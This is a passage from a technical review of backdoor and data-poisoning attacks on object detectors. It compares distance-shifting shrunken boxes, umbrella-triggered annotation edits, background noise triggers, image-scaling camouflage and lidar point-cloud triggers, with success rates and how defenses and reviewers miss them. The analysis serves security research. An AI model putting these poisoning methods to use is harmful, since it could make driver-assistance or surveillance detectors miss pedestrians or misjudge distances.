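The attack on the sheep's position is technically an insertion, because the attacker adds a second, shifted "sheep" box and leaves the original unchanged. The attacker also has to run the training, because the attack needs an extra loss term to control which of the overlapping boxes is more confident. Huo and colleagues report that the attack doesn't work on detectors without non-maximum suppression, such as DETR.

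### How a smaller box changes the distance

*ShrinkBox* makes a much smaller change. Its target is driver assistance that relies on an ordinary camera, without lidar or radar. A YOLO detector finds the cars, and a small network called DECADE estimates how far away each one is, largely from the dimensions of its box. This works because a car twice as far away looks half as tall. The attack describes the relation as

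d = k/h + c

where d is the distance in meters, h is the height of the box in pixels, and k and c are constants fitted to annotated cars in KITTI.

To poison a car's bounding box, the attacker uses the box's height to estimate the car's distance, adds 5 meters, and solves the same formula for the height that matches the new distance. The attacker shrinks the box's width by the same factor and puts a picture of a Poké Ball at the center of the car as the trigger.

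In an illustrative case where k is 1,000 and c is 0, a car whose box is 50 pixels tall and 100 wide is 1,000/50 = 20 meters away. To make the car seem 25 meters away, an attacker has to shrink the box to 1,000/25 = 40 pixels tall and, keeping its proportions, 80 wide. The new box has 36% less area and an IoU of 0.64 with the original. If the car keeps seeming 5 meters farther away than it is, a collision warning meant to sound at 20 meters will sound at 15, which is half a second late for a driver closing in at 10 meters per second.

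The same 5 meters requires a larger change to the boxes of nearby cars. With these constants, the box of a car 10 meters away shrinks from 100 pixels to 67, which gives an IoU of 0.44. At 50 meters, the box shrinks from 20 pixels to 18, which gives an IoU of 0.83. The poisoned boxes are therefore easiest to notice on the cars closest to a collision.

In the most lenient version of the ASR, the attack succeeds if the predicted height is closer to the shrunken box's height than to the original's, which means below 45 pixels for the car at 20 meters. Stricter versions require a height closer to 40 pixels.

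However, the count includes only predictions whose IoU with the shrunken box reaches 0.6, which could inflate the ASR. Suppose the trigger has no effect on the car at 10 meters and the detector predicts its full box. That box has an IoU of 0.44 with the shrunken one, so the failed attack isn't counted. With the illustrative constants, this happens for every car closer than about 17 meters. Cars that the detector misses aren't counted either.

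### Larger models learn the attack from less poison

The *ShrinkBox* experiments covered three sizes each of YOLOv9 and YOLOv10, at nine poison rates. Cars were eligible only if they were between 10 and 60 meters away, not cut off by the edge of the image, and not largely hidden by other objects. This left 14,800 eligible boxes in the training set.

The best-known result is an ASR of 96.4% for YOLOv9m, the medium-sized YOLOv9, at a poison rate of 4%. The 4% appears to be a share of all boxes in the training set, while the poison rates below are shares of the eligible boxes.

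At low poisoning rates, larger models were more susceptible. With 2% of the eligible boxes poisoned, the ASR was 81.5% for the tiny YOLOv9, 88.3% for the small and 91.9% for the medium. With 1% poisoned, the ASR was about 31% for the smallest YOLOv10 and 87.3% for the medium. The researchers attribute this to larger models' greater learning capacity. With 20% poisoned, the three sizes of YOLOv9 had almost the same ASR.

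The attack also increased DECADE's average error on triggered cars from 1.67 to 5.51 meters. The higher figure seems to come from a YOLOv9m trained with half of the eligible boxes poisoned, not from the model with the 4% rate. At poisoning rates of 10% to 20%, which the researchers recommend to an attacker, the error was still about 5 meters for all six models.

The Poké Ball patch might itself disturb the distance estimates, since it is 40% as tall as the car's box. *ShrinkBox* does not test an unpoisoned detector on cars with the patch, a control that Chan and colleagues ran for deletion. The weakest model, the smallest YOLOv10, gives a rough upper limit on the patch's effect. With an ASR of about 31%, it had an average error of 2.56 meters, compared with 1.71 for the same model trained on clean data. If the patch adds a similar amount in every model, it accounts for at most 0.9 meters,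 far less than the full increase.

### Are shrunken boxes nearly undetectable?

*ShrinkBox* calls the attack nearly undetectable by manual inspection or standard accuracy scores. Its only evidence that manual inspection would miss the attack is one example image, in which a box has lost 34% of its area and still looks reasonable. The paper reports no study with human reviewers and no automated check of the annotations.

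The claim is plausible for the boxes alone. As mentioned earlier, crowd workers have accepted boxes with an IoU below 0.5, and most of the shrunken boxes would be closer to the original than that. But the example image assumes an invisible trigger, whereas the experiments used an opaque Poké Ball, described in the paper as conspicuous. At a rate of 10%, 1,480 cars in 6,699 training images have a Poké Ball on them. A random sample of 50 images would contain 11 of these cars on average, so a reviewer could see that something was wrong without measuring any boxes.

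An automated check might also work. KITTI's annotations include each car's true distance, and for eligible cars, the fitted formula predicts that distance from a correct box with an average error of 1.69 meters. A shrunken box would make the car seem about 5 meters too far away. A group of these boxes, all wrong in the same direction and on cars with the same patch, should stand out. This check isn't possible for datasets that don't record distances.

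The claim about accuracy scores depends on which boxes the test treats as correct. *ShrinkBox* scores triggered images against shrunken boxes, so a detector that has learned the attack perfectly loses no accuracy. Even so, scores dropped on triggered images at low poison rates, because the models had not fully learned to shrink their boxes. With 1% of the eligible boxes poisoned, AP for cars was 15.3 points lower on triggered images than on clean ones for the tiny YOLOv9, 8.2 points lower for the small one and 6.8 points lower for the medium one. At rates of 10% and 20%, the gap was at most 1.5 points.

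If a tester had triggered images with correct boxes, a successful attack would be visible too. The shrunken box in the example has an IoU of 0.64 with the correct one. It counts as a correct detection at a threshold of 0.5 but passes only three of the ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, so an average over all ten would fall sharply. Most buyers have no triggered images, so the attack would be as hard for them to notice as other backdoors.

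### What further training removes

The backdoors from inserted and deleted boxes, as described earlier, survived when Chan and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned COCO detectors, that is, trained them further on clean VOC images. Class changes did not hold up nearly as well:

| Attack | Faster R-CNN, before | Faster R-CNN, after | YOLOv3, before | YOLOv3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation (inserted boxes) | 95.4% | 93.8% | 95.8% | 92.1% |
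| Disappearance (deleted boxes) | 80.0% | 63.0% | 57.4% | 50.9% |
| Regional misclassification | 62.8% | 18.1% | 59.4% | 17.6% |
| Global misclassification | 47.4% | 13.9% | 48.5% | 14.5% |

Fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of the class-change attacks by about 70%, far more than it did for the other attacks. The size of each drop is approximate because ASR was measured on COCO images before fine-tuning and on VOC images afterward.

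Chan and colleagues attribute the difference to what the detector has to learn in each attack. It only needs to remember the trigger to generate a false object, but to change an object's class, it has to connect the trigger with the features of many different objects. Those features can differ between datasets. In VOC, for example, the class "tv" includes computer monitors and laptops, while COCO uses it only for televisions. After fine-tuning, the trigger made the detector label 5% of "tv" objects as people, compared with 38% of cars.

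This would also explain why the disappearance attack survived, since it targeted only people, a class that is much the same in both datasets. But the attacks also differed in trigger size and poison rate, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of edit.

Fine-tuning on clean images was less effective at removing class-change backdoors when the images came from the same dataset. Dunnett and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned traffic-sign detectors on 50 or 100 clean images from the original collection. The backdoor remained a serious threat on every detector except FCOS, where one of two fine-tuning methods largely removed it. This result is consistent with Chan's explanation, because the sign classes stayed the same, but 100 images may also be too few to remove a backdoor.

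Backdoors rank differently under Zeng's defense, which cleans incoming images, than under fine-tuning. With the chessboard trigger, the defense reduced the ASR of class changes to between 1.5% and 17.4%. That made them easier to block than disappearance but harder than generation, which was the hardest backdoor to remove by fine-tuning. Neither comparison included shrunken boxes.

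## Can an attack work by editing annotations alone?

An attacker who can edit annotations but not images can still plant a backdoor in a detector. The trigger has to be something the photographs already show, such as a person under an umbrella. Zhao and colleagues ran the most thorough test of such an attack on detectors, and their backdoor worked in more than 95% of video frames on average. But the test used only one trigger, two versions of YOLO and less than five minutes of video.

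The attacker searches the dataset for a visible feature, then gives false annotations to the objects that have it. The earlier calculation of the best confidence still applies, because training doesn't depend on whether an attacker or a photographer put the feature in the picture. Papers on classifiers call annotation-only poisoning a "clean-image" attack.

### Combinations of ordinary objects

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features*, made triggers out of objects that a model already knows. For image classifiers, they pasted parts of two photographs together. For detectors, they also tried a version without pasting. They searched the annotations for two objects in a certain arrangement and trained YOLOv3 to report the combination as something else:

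| Dataset | Arrangement | Reported as | mAP on triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Person holding an umbrella overhead | Traffic light | 76.9% |
| COCO | Person walking a dog | Stop sign | 75.0% |
| COCO | Cake and knife | Bowl | 64.5% |
| VOC | Person with a dog | Motorcycle | 65.4% |
| VOC | Chair and dining table | Bicycle | 69.7% |
| ILSVRC | Person with a tie | Hot dog | 55.1% |
| ILSVRC | Keyboard and mouse | Toaster | 52.1% |

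The last column is mAP at an IoU of 0.5, scored against the attacker's labels, so it can't be compared with an ASR. On ordinary COCO images, the umbrella backdoor lowered mAP only from 56.8% to 56.6%. Real umbrella scenes worked slightly better than pasted ones, which gave 72.7% on triggered images.

Lin and colleagues attribute the low scores on ILSVRC, a large dataset with 200 classes, to its poorer annotations. An attacker who finds triggers by reading the boxes needs them to be accurate. If an annotator forgot to box an umbrella, the search would skip that scene and leave the correct box on the person under it.

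In the experiments above, the attacker also ran the training. *Clean-Image Backdoor* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) instead assumed an attacker who could only change labels. The attack targeted multi-label classifiers, which list the kinds of object in an image without locating them. On COCO, the trigger was a person, a car and a traffic light appearing in the same image, as they did in about 1.5% of the training images. The attacker removed "traffic light" from the labels of those images.

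Two classifiers trained on the altered labels then failed to report the traffic light in 89% and 96% of triggered test images. These figures include only images that unpoisoned versions of the classifiers got right. Those versions failed on 10% and 37% of the triggered images.

To choose a trigger, the attacker discards combinations with too many categories, then those that are too rare or too common, and picks the most harmful of the rest. Chen and colleagues found that short combinations work better. If the trigger is a person, a car and a traffic light together, a photograph with only the person and the light keeps its correct labels and still teaches the classifier to report the light. Triggers with more categories have more of these partial matches. Chen and colleagues expect their attack to work on detectors too, but did not test it on one.

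### Triggers for images with a single label

When each image has only one label, an attacker can't use a combination of labels as a trigger, so *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) uses properties of the picture instead. For example, if every training photograph taken on a cloudy day is labeled "ship", a classifier may learn to answer "ship" whenever the sky is gray. Any cloudy-day photographs that keep their correct labels weaken this association.

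The actual experiments used a less visible feature, a weighted sum of the pixel values in one corner of the image. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the attacker relabeled the 5% of images with the highest sums. One classifier then assigned the attacker's class to 90% of the test images that already had the feature. When the attacker slightly altered other images to give them the feature, the attack success rate was 48%.

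The trigger doesn't always have to be in the training images. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh) presents FLIP, a method that chooses label changes that make a classifier behave as if it had trained on images with an added trigger. But the attacker has to prepare these changes on a substitute model. Xu, Yang and colleagues found that FLIP depends heavily on the substitute having the same architecture as the victim's model (*Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*).

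### The cost of using a natural trigger

If the trigger is a feature that occurs naturally in 5% of the training images, it will also occur in about 5% of ordinary test images, and the backdoor will cause errors on them. A tester may therefore see these errors without knowing that there is a trigger.

Xu and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy by repeating Chen's attack on VOC with 5% of the images poisoned. The attack success rate was 85% to 88%. Mean AP across all classes fell by only about 2 points, but AP for the class whose labels the attacker had changed fell by about 20 points.

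Their own attack, published in 2026, lessens this drawback. They train an image generator to find a feature that is easy to learn and unrelated to the class of the object. Across six classification datasets, relabeling 0.5% of the images gave an average ASR of 92% and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. On the multi-label VOC task, though, the attack's ASR was 68% to 70%, well below Chen's. The attacker also has to run an image through the generator to activate the backdoor, which isn't possible for a scene in front of someone else's camera. Xu and colleagues extended the attack to segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel, but not to detection.

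An umbrella is much easier to put in front of a camera than an unusual T-shirt, but the attacker can't stop other people from carrying one. A backdoor linked to umbrellas would affect every pedestrian carrying one as soon as it rained, while a backdoor linked to the T-shirt would stay hidden until someone wore that shirt. The umbrella backdoor could therefore do more harm, but it is also more likely to be discovered.

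### How Zhao's umbrella attack works

CIS-BA, the attack by Zhao and colleagues, uses an arrangement of objects as its trigger, as Lin's does, and assumes an attacker as limited as Chen's. "CIS" stands for "continuous interaction space", meaning the trigger is a range of relative positions between two objects.

To attack the class "person", the attacker first looks for a second class that often overlaps with people. The score for each candidate class is the share of its pairings with people in which the two boxes overlap, plus the average IoU of the pairings. The attacker then picks a common arrangement of the two classes and describes it as a rule about coordinates. For a person under an umbrella, the rule has two parts:

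- The top edge of the person's box lies between the top and bottom edges of the umbrella's box.
- The left and right edges of the person's box both lie within the width of the umbrella's box.

Suppose an umbrella's box runs from 100 to 220 pixels across and from 50 to 120 pixels down. A person's box runs from 130 to 190 pixels across and starts 95 pixels down. This pair qualifies, with 30 pixels to spare on each side. If the person sticks out an elbow and the right edge of their box moves 35 pixels to 225, the pair no longer qualifies.

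The rule doesn't require the person to be holding the umbrella, so someone standing well behind a parasol could also qualify. Lin and colleagues used a stricter rule, which required a minimum overlap and limited how much the two boxes could differ in area, so that both objects would be at a similar distance from the camera.

The 1,779 COCO training images with umbrella scenes (1.5% of the total) contain 3,645 qualifying pairs, about two per image. Zhao and colleagues changed the person's class to "stop sign" in one version of the attack and deleted the person's box in the other. They appear to have altered every qualifying pair, which is the most favorable case for the attacker according to the earlier calculation.

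They then fine-tuned YOLOv3 for 10 epochs and YOLOv8 for 15, starting from official pretrained weights. They changed only the batch size, to avoid running out of memory. The attack therefore needed no special loss term, but they did not test it on a detector trained from scratch.

### Results on nine videos

The tests used nine videos, filmed with a phone at 60 frames per second. In six, a person stayed under an umbrella while the light, viewing angle or distance (1 to 17 meters) changed. In the other three, which used different combinations of two people and two umbrellas, the person and umbrella moved in and out of the qualifying arrangement.

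The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for frames with a qualifying pair. For frames without one, it gives the false trigger rate, the share of those frames in which the attack's effect appeared anyway.

| Test | YOLOv3, class change | YOLOv3, deletion | YOLOv8, class change | YOLOv8, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, varied light, angle and distance | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
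| ASR, changing arrangement | 98.0% | 95.4% | 96.6% | 95.9% |
| False trigger rate, average of three videos | 1.1% | 0.5% | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| False trigger rate, worst video | 1.5% | 1.4% | 11.0% | 4.5% |

The weakest results in the first six videos were around 96%, when the person turned all the way around or walked up to 17 meters from the camera. The attack can also affect the umbrella. On YOLOv3, the ASR was almost 100% when the attacker changed the class of both the person and the umbrella, 98% when they changed the person's class and deleted the umbrella, and 95% when they deleted both.

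Most failures in the weakest video occurred when the arrangement was close to the limits of the rule. In the example above, a person 1 pixel inside the umbrella's width qualifies and a person 1 pixel outside it does not, although the two scenes look almost identical. A detector can't learn such a sharp boundary exactly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use a larger umbrella to keep the arrangement away from the boundary.

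The videos contain 17,100 frames, which is 4 minutes and 45 seconds of footage at 60 frames per second. Neighboring frames are nearly identical, so the frames are far from independent tests. The paper also reports no ASR for umbrella scenes in COCO's validation set, where people and settings would vary much more.

The paper also doesn't report how often an unpoisoned detector misses the person in these videos. An umbrella can hide someone's head, so a detector might miss some people even without a backdoor. The false trigger rates suggest this effect is small, at least in the last three videos. When the arrangement didn't qualify as a trigger, the backdoored detectors missed the person in at most 4.5% of frames. For class changes, it is also unclear whether a frame counted as a success if the detector reported both a stop sign and a person.

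Heat maps of YOLOv3's output support the idea that the detector learned the arrangement. In a picture of three people, only the one under an umbrella had a high score for "stop sign". The high score appeared on a 40 by 40 grid but not on the finer 80 by 80 grid. Zhao and colleagues think each cell of the finer grid draws on too little of the image to include both the person and the umbrella. If so, the attack may be weaker on people who appear very small, since detectors use finer grids for smaller objects.

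### How many umbrella scenes does the attacker need?

The attack success rate leveled off once more than 0.9% of training images were poisoned. If an arrangement appears in a smaller share of images than that, Zhao and colleagues advise choosing another. A dataset recorded on dry motorways, for example, might contain no umbrellas.

The threshold applies only to class changes and comes from YOLOv3 on a single video. Deletion may need more images, as Zhao and colleagues consider it the harder attack. They do not say whether the unpoisoned umbrella scenes stayed in the training set. If those scenes stayed, with correct boxes, the attacker had to alter about 60% of the umbrella scenes to outweigh them. If they were removed, the threshold only shows how many examples the detector needs, and the effect of altering just some of the scenes is unknown.

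Lin and colleagues' results suggest that 0.9% is not a general minimum. Their three attacks on COCO poisoned 836 images on average, about 0.7% of the dataset, and still produced the mAP values of 65% to 77% in the earlier table. But they assumed an attacker who controlled training, and they measured success differently.

### Would the victim notice?

On COCO's validation set, the class change lowered YOLOv3's mAP at an IoU of 0.5 from 68.9% to 68.0%, the largest drop among the four poisoned models. Deletion lowered YOLOv3's mAP to 68.6%, and YOLOv8's mAP changed by less than 0.2 points under either attack. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a user could hardly detect the backdoor from a performance test.

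A drop of 0.9 points in mAP could come from one of COCO's 80 classes losing 72 points of AP while the other 79 stayed the same, or from small changes in many classes. Zhao and colleagues don't report AP by class, so we can't tell from their results which happened.

A tester who checked each class separately might see a successful backdoor sharply lower precision for "stop sign". If umbrella scenes are as common in the 5,000 validation images as in the training set, about 75 validation images contain the trigger. The detector would report people in those images as stop signs, and COCO has far fewer real stop signs than people. The deletion attack would be harder to see this way, because people under umbrellas are a small share of all the people in COCO.

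Reviewers could also catch the attack before training. *ShrinkBox* argues that missing boxes and plainly wrong classes are "strikingly detectable" in both manual and automated inspection, while Zhao and colleagues call label poisoning stealthy. Neither paper tested whether reviewers notice the changes. In the umbrella attack, a person labeled "stop sign" is probably easier to catch than a missing box, because the wrong label is obvious to anyone who opens the image. A missing box looks like an ordinary oversight unless someone compares images with and without umbrellas.

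Zhao and colleagues tested defenses that examine the trained detector or its inputs. Detector Cleanse, which pastes pieces of other objects over a detected object and measures the change in class scores, flagged 5 of 30 triggered samples in the class-change attack and 1 of 30 in the deletion attack. They attribute this to the pasted pieces disturbing the arrangement, which switches off the trigger. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the detector showed nothing unusual. The researchers also argue that DJANGO, which is designed to reconstruct a trigger as a small visual pattern, can't find a spatial relation, but they report no measurements for it.

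Results from classifiers suggest that software for finding wrong labels could also perform poorly. Xu and colleagues tried CleanLab, a widely used tool that flags examples in which the model has low confidence. CleanLab failed because the false labels followed a consistent pattern, so the model learned them with high confidence. However, their attack used a feature selected for being easy to learn, and an umbrella may be harder to learn. For multi-label classifiers, *Defending against Clean-Image Backdoor Attack in Multi-Label Classification* (2024) proposes a defense based on differences in how a model's weights converge during training.

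### Other triggers and other detectors

Zhao and colleagues tested only umbrellas as a trigger. Other common arrangements would plausibly work too, since all seven in Lin's study did to some degree. The evidence that the attack would work on other detectors is weaker, because both groups used only detectors from the YOLO family. Deleting boxes has often worked much less well on Faster R-CNN, as described earlier, and its second stage classifies each person from a region that may leave out part of the umbrella. A transformer such as DETR, which draws on the whole image, might learn the arrangement more easily.

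No one seems to have published a replication of CIS-BA so far, and no other annotation-only attack designed for detectors has clearly emerged in 2026. Writing in April 2026, Liu and colleagues compared their attack with nine earlier backdoor attacks, none of them annotation-only. Replicating CIS-BA would be fairly easy, because COCO is public and the trigger rule needs only the coordinates in its annotation file. Researchers could train Faster R-CNN and DETR on the same altered file and test them on the umbrella scenes in COCO's validation set.

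## Can an attack work when every box is correct?

An attacker can also do the reverse of the umbrella attack and alter only the images, so that every box and class still matches what a person sees. Such clean-annotation poisoning has made detectors miss objects, report objects that aren't there, and assign objects the wrong class. Its success depends heavily on the detector and the size of the trigger. For disappearance on COCO, the reported attack success rate (ASR) ranges from 32% to over 99%.

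### Triggers in the empty parts of a picture

The attack by Cheng and colleagues exploits the fact that background has no labels. They scattered five small squares of random noise over each poisoned COCO image, outside every annotated box. The annotations stay correct because a square of noise isn't an object in any of COCO's 80 classes. During training, the area around each square counts as a negative sample, like any other background. To use the backdoor, the attacker puts the same square on an object of any class, and the detector treats that object as background.

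The earlier calculation of the best confidence doesn't predict this result because it covers only things that appear in training, and no object in this training set carries the square. The detector has to extend what it learned from squares on walls and sky to a square on a bus, which the loss doesn't require.

To create false objects, Cheng and colleagues put the square in the center of every hair dryer in the training set. The hair dryers already had boxes with the right class name. The detector then learned to report a hair dryer wherever it saw the square, even on empty background. Because hair dryers are rare in COCO, the attack altered only 0.16% of the images, or about 190.

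| Detector | Images poisoned for disappearance | ASR, disappearance | ASR, generation | Objects an unpoisoned detector loses under the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 10% | 93.5% | 99.1% | 6.6% |
| YOLOv8 | 10% | 85.9% | 96.3% | 2.5% |
| DETR | 100% | 50.7% | 94.2% | 1.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 77.0% | 91.9% | 2.5% |

An object counted as having disappeared only if it was at least five times as wide and as tall as the square, and the same detector found it when the square was absent. The last column shows that little of the effect comes from the square covering part of the object.

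For DETR and Faster R-CNN, the attacker altered every training image, and the paper reports no results for lower poisoning rates. Both detectors give background a low weight, as described earlier, which may be why they need so many poisoned examples, but Cheng and colleagues didn't test this. On YOLOv3, the ASR was 92% to 94% at every poisoning rate they tested from 5% to 50%, but only 43.9% at 1%. They tested no rates between 1% and 5%, so the lowest rate that keeps the ASR above 90% could be anywhere in that range.

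Poisoning every image raised YOLOv3's ASR to 99.5% and left its mAP at 43.4%, compared with 44.3% for a clean model. Deleting boxes at that rate does much more damage, because the detector runs out of normal examples. With background triggers, every real object keeps its box and its usual appearance, so the detector can still learn to find it.

The hair dryer attack may leave the detector unable to recognize ordinary hair dryers in use, because every hair dryer in the training set carried the square. mAP fell by 0.1 to 0.9 points, but it is averaged over 80 classes, so a failure in one class would barely change it. The paper doesn't report AP for hair dryers, but a tester could check with a few pictures of ordinary ones.

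YOLOv3 learned to link the square with background within one epoch and took somewhat longer to link it with a class. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the square resembles simple background textures such as brick or calm water. Yet the generation attack ended with the higher attack success rate on all four detectors, just as Chan and colleagues' inserted boxes worked better than their deleted ones.

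Both backdoors also survived further training on 21,000 clean images, with the ASR staying above 90% for disappearance and near 100% for generation. On BDD100K, a separate set of driving images, the ASR was 97.5% for disappearance and 91.2% for generation. In all of these tests, the square was added digitally.

### When the trigger changes size

A printed trigger looks smaller when it is farther from the camera. Cheng and colleagues used squares of the same size in training and testing, and Dunnett and colleagues suspected that this flattered the attack. They repeated it on COCO with a blue square, once at a fixed size and once scaled to a tenth of each object's shorter side. They also trained detectors on background squares of varied sizes. The table gives the ASR, with their result for deleted boxes in the last column:

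| Detector | Fixed size in training and test | Fixed size in training, scaled in test | Varied sizes in training, scaled in test | Deleted boxes, scaled in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 56.0% | 33.4% | 55.2% | 35.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 61.8% | 38.2% | 61.9% | 39.7% |
| DINO | 50.7% | 32.2% | 79.9% | 97.4% |

Scaling the trigger weakened the original attack by 19 to 24 points. Training on varied trigger sizes made up for this loss, and on DINO the gain was considerably larger than the loss.

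The last two columns come closest to a direct comparison of correct and false annotations. On FCOS and Faster R-CNN, attackers hid objects more effectively by leaving every box in place and putting triggers in the background than by putting triggers on objects and deleting their boxes. On DINO, deletion worked better. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* describes clean-label attacks on classifiers as generally less effective and needing higher poison rates. That pattern doesn't hold consistently for detection, probably because an image already contains plenty of background, the "class" that a disappearance attack needs.

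The comparison has some weaknesses. Dunnett and colleagues took each attack's poison rate from its original paper, so the rates differ. The version with varied sizes also lowered clean mAP from 39.2% to 35.5% on FCOS, from 37.0% to 35.1% on Faster R-CNN and from 50.4% to 38.5% on DINO. Cheng and colleagues had found a drop of less than a point, and neither paper explains the difference. Dunnett and colleagues also left this attack out of their traffic-sign tests, so there are no results with physical triggers.

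### Pictures that change when they shrink

*TransCAB* relies on the disguise mentioned earlier, in which an image shows something else once the training program shrinks it.

This is possible because common scaling methods ignore most of the pixels. If a program shrinks an image to a fifth of its width and height by keeping the nearest pixel at each position, it uses only one pixel in 25. Whoever controls those pixels controls the whole small image. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, identify this uneven use of pixels as the root cause. People don't notice the altered pixels at full size because they are so thinly spread.

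In *TransCAB*, the full-size image shows a scene with a person edited out and correct boxes around everything else. When the training program shrinks the image, the person reappears, wearing the trigger T-shirt, without a box. For a class change, the full-size image has a dining table where the person was, with a correct "dining table" box. After shrinking, that box contains the person.

This has the same effect on the detector as deleting or renaming a box. Even an honest annotator who draws every box from the full-size photographs would produce the false training targets.

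The two versions of the scene have to match. When the researchers hid the T-shirt scenes inside unrelated photographs, the boxes no longer fitted anything in the small images, and the class change failed almost completely. The disappearance attack still worked, but the detector missed other people and objects, such as bicycles, as well as the wearer.

Twenty poisoned images out of 14,041 were enough to attack YOLOv4, although success depended on which twenty were used. The weaker of two random sets had more people with their backs to the camera and covered the scenes less evenly. The researchers then chose images that mostly showed people facing the camera and were spread across the scenes. Three sets selected this way gave average success rates of 90%, 94% and 91% on 16 test videos.

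A set of 20 poisoned images had an attack success rate (ASR) of 95% on YOLOv4 but only 36% on CenterNet at the same input size. The researchers take this to mean that CenterNet needs more poisoned images. When 0.2% of the images (about 28) were poisoned, CenterNet's ASR was 74% with a random set and 84% with a selected one. At 0.5%, it was 98%. The selected set and the 0.5% set also reached 98% to 99% on YOLOv4, and the researchers conclude that the attack transfers well between detectors. The disguise depends on the input size and the scaling method, not on the detector.

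### How to defeat the disguise

An image made for a 416-by-416-pixel input may show nothing unusual at 512 by 512. *TransCAB* assumes that the attacker knows the input size, which is reasonable when users keep the default settings. YOLOv4 has three common input sizes, so the researchers suggest preparing a separate set of images for each, about 60 images in all. *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023) makes a single image work at several sizes. Its examples show visible flaws when the full-size image is only 448 pixels wide and almost none at 1,024 pixels.

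*TransCAB* also needed large images. The disguise was hard to see when the full-size image was five times as wide as the small one, and slightly visible at three times. For a 416-pixel input, a full-size image five times as wide is 2,080 pixels across. Most VOC photographs are about 500 pixels wide, so files that large would stand out there, but not in a collection of recent phone pictures.

A reviewer who opens the images after the training program has resized them sees the images the detector trains on, in which a person in a blue T-shirt has no box. At that point the attack is no better hidden than an ordinary box deletion. However, a random sample of 200 resized images would have only a 25% chance of including any of the 20 poisoned ones.

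Changing the resizing for the whole dataset is therefore safer. A user can choose an unusual input size, or shrink each image to a random intermediate size before resizing it to the final one. *TransCAB* confirms that the intermediate step breaks the attack, provided the intermediate size isn't a whole multiple of the final size. A user can also choose area scaling, which removes the cause by giving every pixel equal weight.

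The user cannot tell from any of these measures that someone tampered with the data. *Decamouflage* (2020) offers methods to detect disguised images, and the *TransCAB* researchers tested them on 34 poisoned and 34 normal images. One method missed all 34 poisoned images. Another, which shrinks and re-enlarges each image and measures the change, missed 13 poisoned images and wrongly flagged 6 normal ones. The researchers explain that the two versions of a scene differ only where the person stands, so the measured change is small.

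Quiring and colleagues later did much better at detecting small local changes. An attacker has to alter pixels at regular intervals, which leaves peaks in the image's frequency spectrum. A defender who knows the input size can calculate where those peaks should be. Checking for them there caught 90% of images in which only a small area changed, while earlier methods failed. An attacker who knows about this check can evade it, but a different check, which compares neighboring pixels, held up better and caught at least three out of four locally altered images. Quiring and colleagues tested small hidden triggers, not *TransCAB*'s images, so it is still unclear how well their methods would work against this attack.

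### Changing a class without a wrong label

Making a detector misname an object when every label is correct is harder without a disguise. In *Mirage*, Parsons and Li (2026) attempt this for detectors that use lidar, which represents a scene as a cloud of points. They first use a substitute detector to shape a ball of points so that it resembles a car to that detector. They then add the ball to cars in the training data, which keep their correct "car" boxes. After training, they put the ball on a pedestrian or cyclist.

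With 16 of 3,260 training frames poisoned, the PointPillars detector missed the original pedestrian or cyclist and reported a car nearby in 73% of cases. With a ball of random points used in the same way, it did this in 42% of cases. The random ball still caused the detector to miss the pedestrian or cyclist every time, so the careful shaping helps only to produce the false car.

The result is weaker than 73% makes it sound, because a "car" counted even with a confidence as low as 0.1 and a position up to 3 meters away. The detector's mAP on clean data also fell by 6.1 points, though the paper describes its performance as close to normal. On another detector, SECOND, with 10% of the frames poisoned and looser rules for success, the random ball did better than the shaped one (56.5% against 47.5%). The shaped ball did better when a car needed a confidence of 0.5. All of these tests were in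 simulation, and whether a physical object could produce the same points is untested.

### Who can change the pictures, and who can change the boxes?

Parsons and Li argue that attackers who can edit annotations are less realistic than those who can't. They write that crowd-sourced labels are reviewed and that car companies tightly control their own labeling. For the umbrella attack, Zhao and colleagues instead assume an attacker who can access only the annotations.

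Some attackers can change the boxes, while others can only affect what the images show. Someone at the company that labeled nuScenes could have changed boxes, but altering the photographs would have been pointless if nuTonomy, which recorded them, trained on its own copies. An outsider could only have left an object where the cars would record it, which is how Parsons and Li imagine their attack. A volunteer who contributes photographs is in a similar position to the outsider, but fully controls the pixels of a few images.

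*DETOUR*, the attack by Liu and colleagues, removes, relabels or adds boxes in the poisoned images, so it isn't clean-annotation poisoning. It can be mistaken for that because its trigger is an ordinary mug, which makes the images less suspicious.

One of Liu's preliminary experiments shows a risk of combining image and annotation changes. The trigger was too faint for DETR to pick up, but the false class names still affected training, and the detector's accuracy in naming ordinary objects fell from above 90% to between 40% and 60%. In a clean-annotation attack, a trigger that is too faint should do much less harm, since all the training targets are still right. The attack would fail without giving anyone a reason to investigate.

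The table compares the two image-only attacks on camera images with the umbrella attack:

| | Cheng and colleagues | *TransCAB* | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Altering or contributing images | The same, plus knowledge of input size and scaling method | Editing the annotations of existing images |
| Images changed or relabeled | About 5,900 (5% of COCO) for a disappearance ASR of 93% on YOLOv3; about 190 for generation | 20 of 14,041 | 1,779 of 118,287 |
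| Effects shown | Disappearance, generation | Disappearance, class change | Disappearance, class change |
| What a reviewer sees | Correct boxes, and squares of noise | Correct boxes in a normal-looking photograph | A normal photograph with a missing or wrong box |
| Evidence in the files | The squares | A regular pattern in the pixels, and a different picture after shrinking | False or missing lines in the annotation file |

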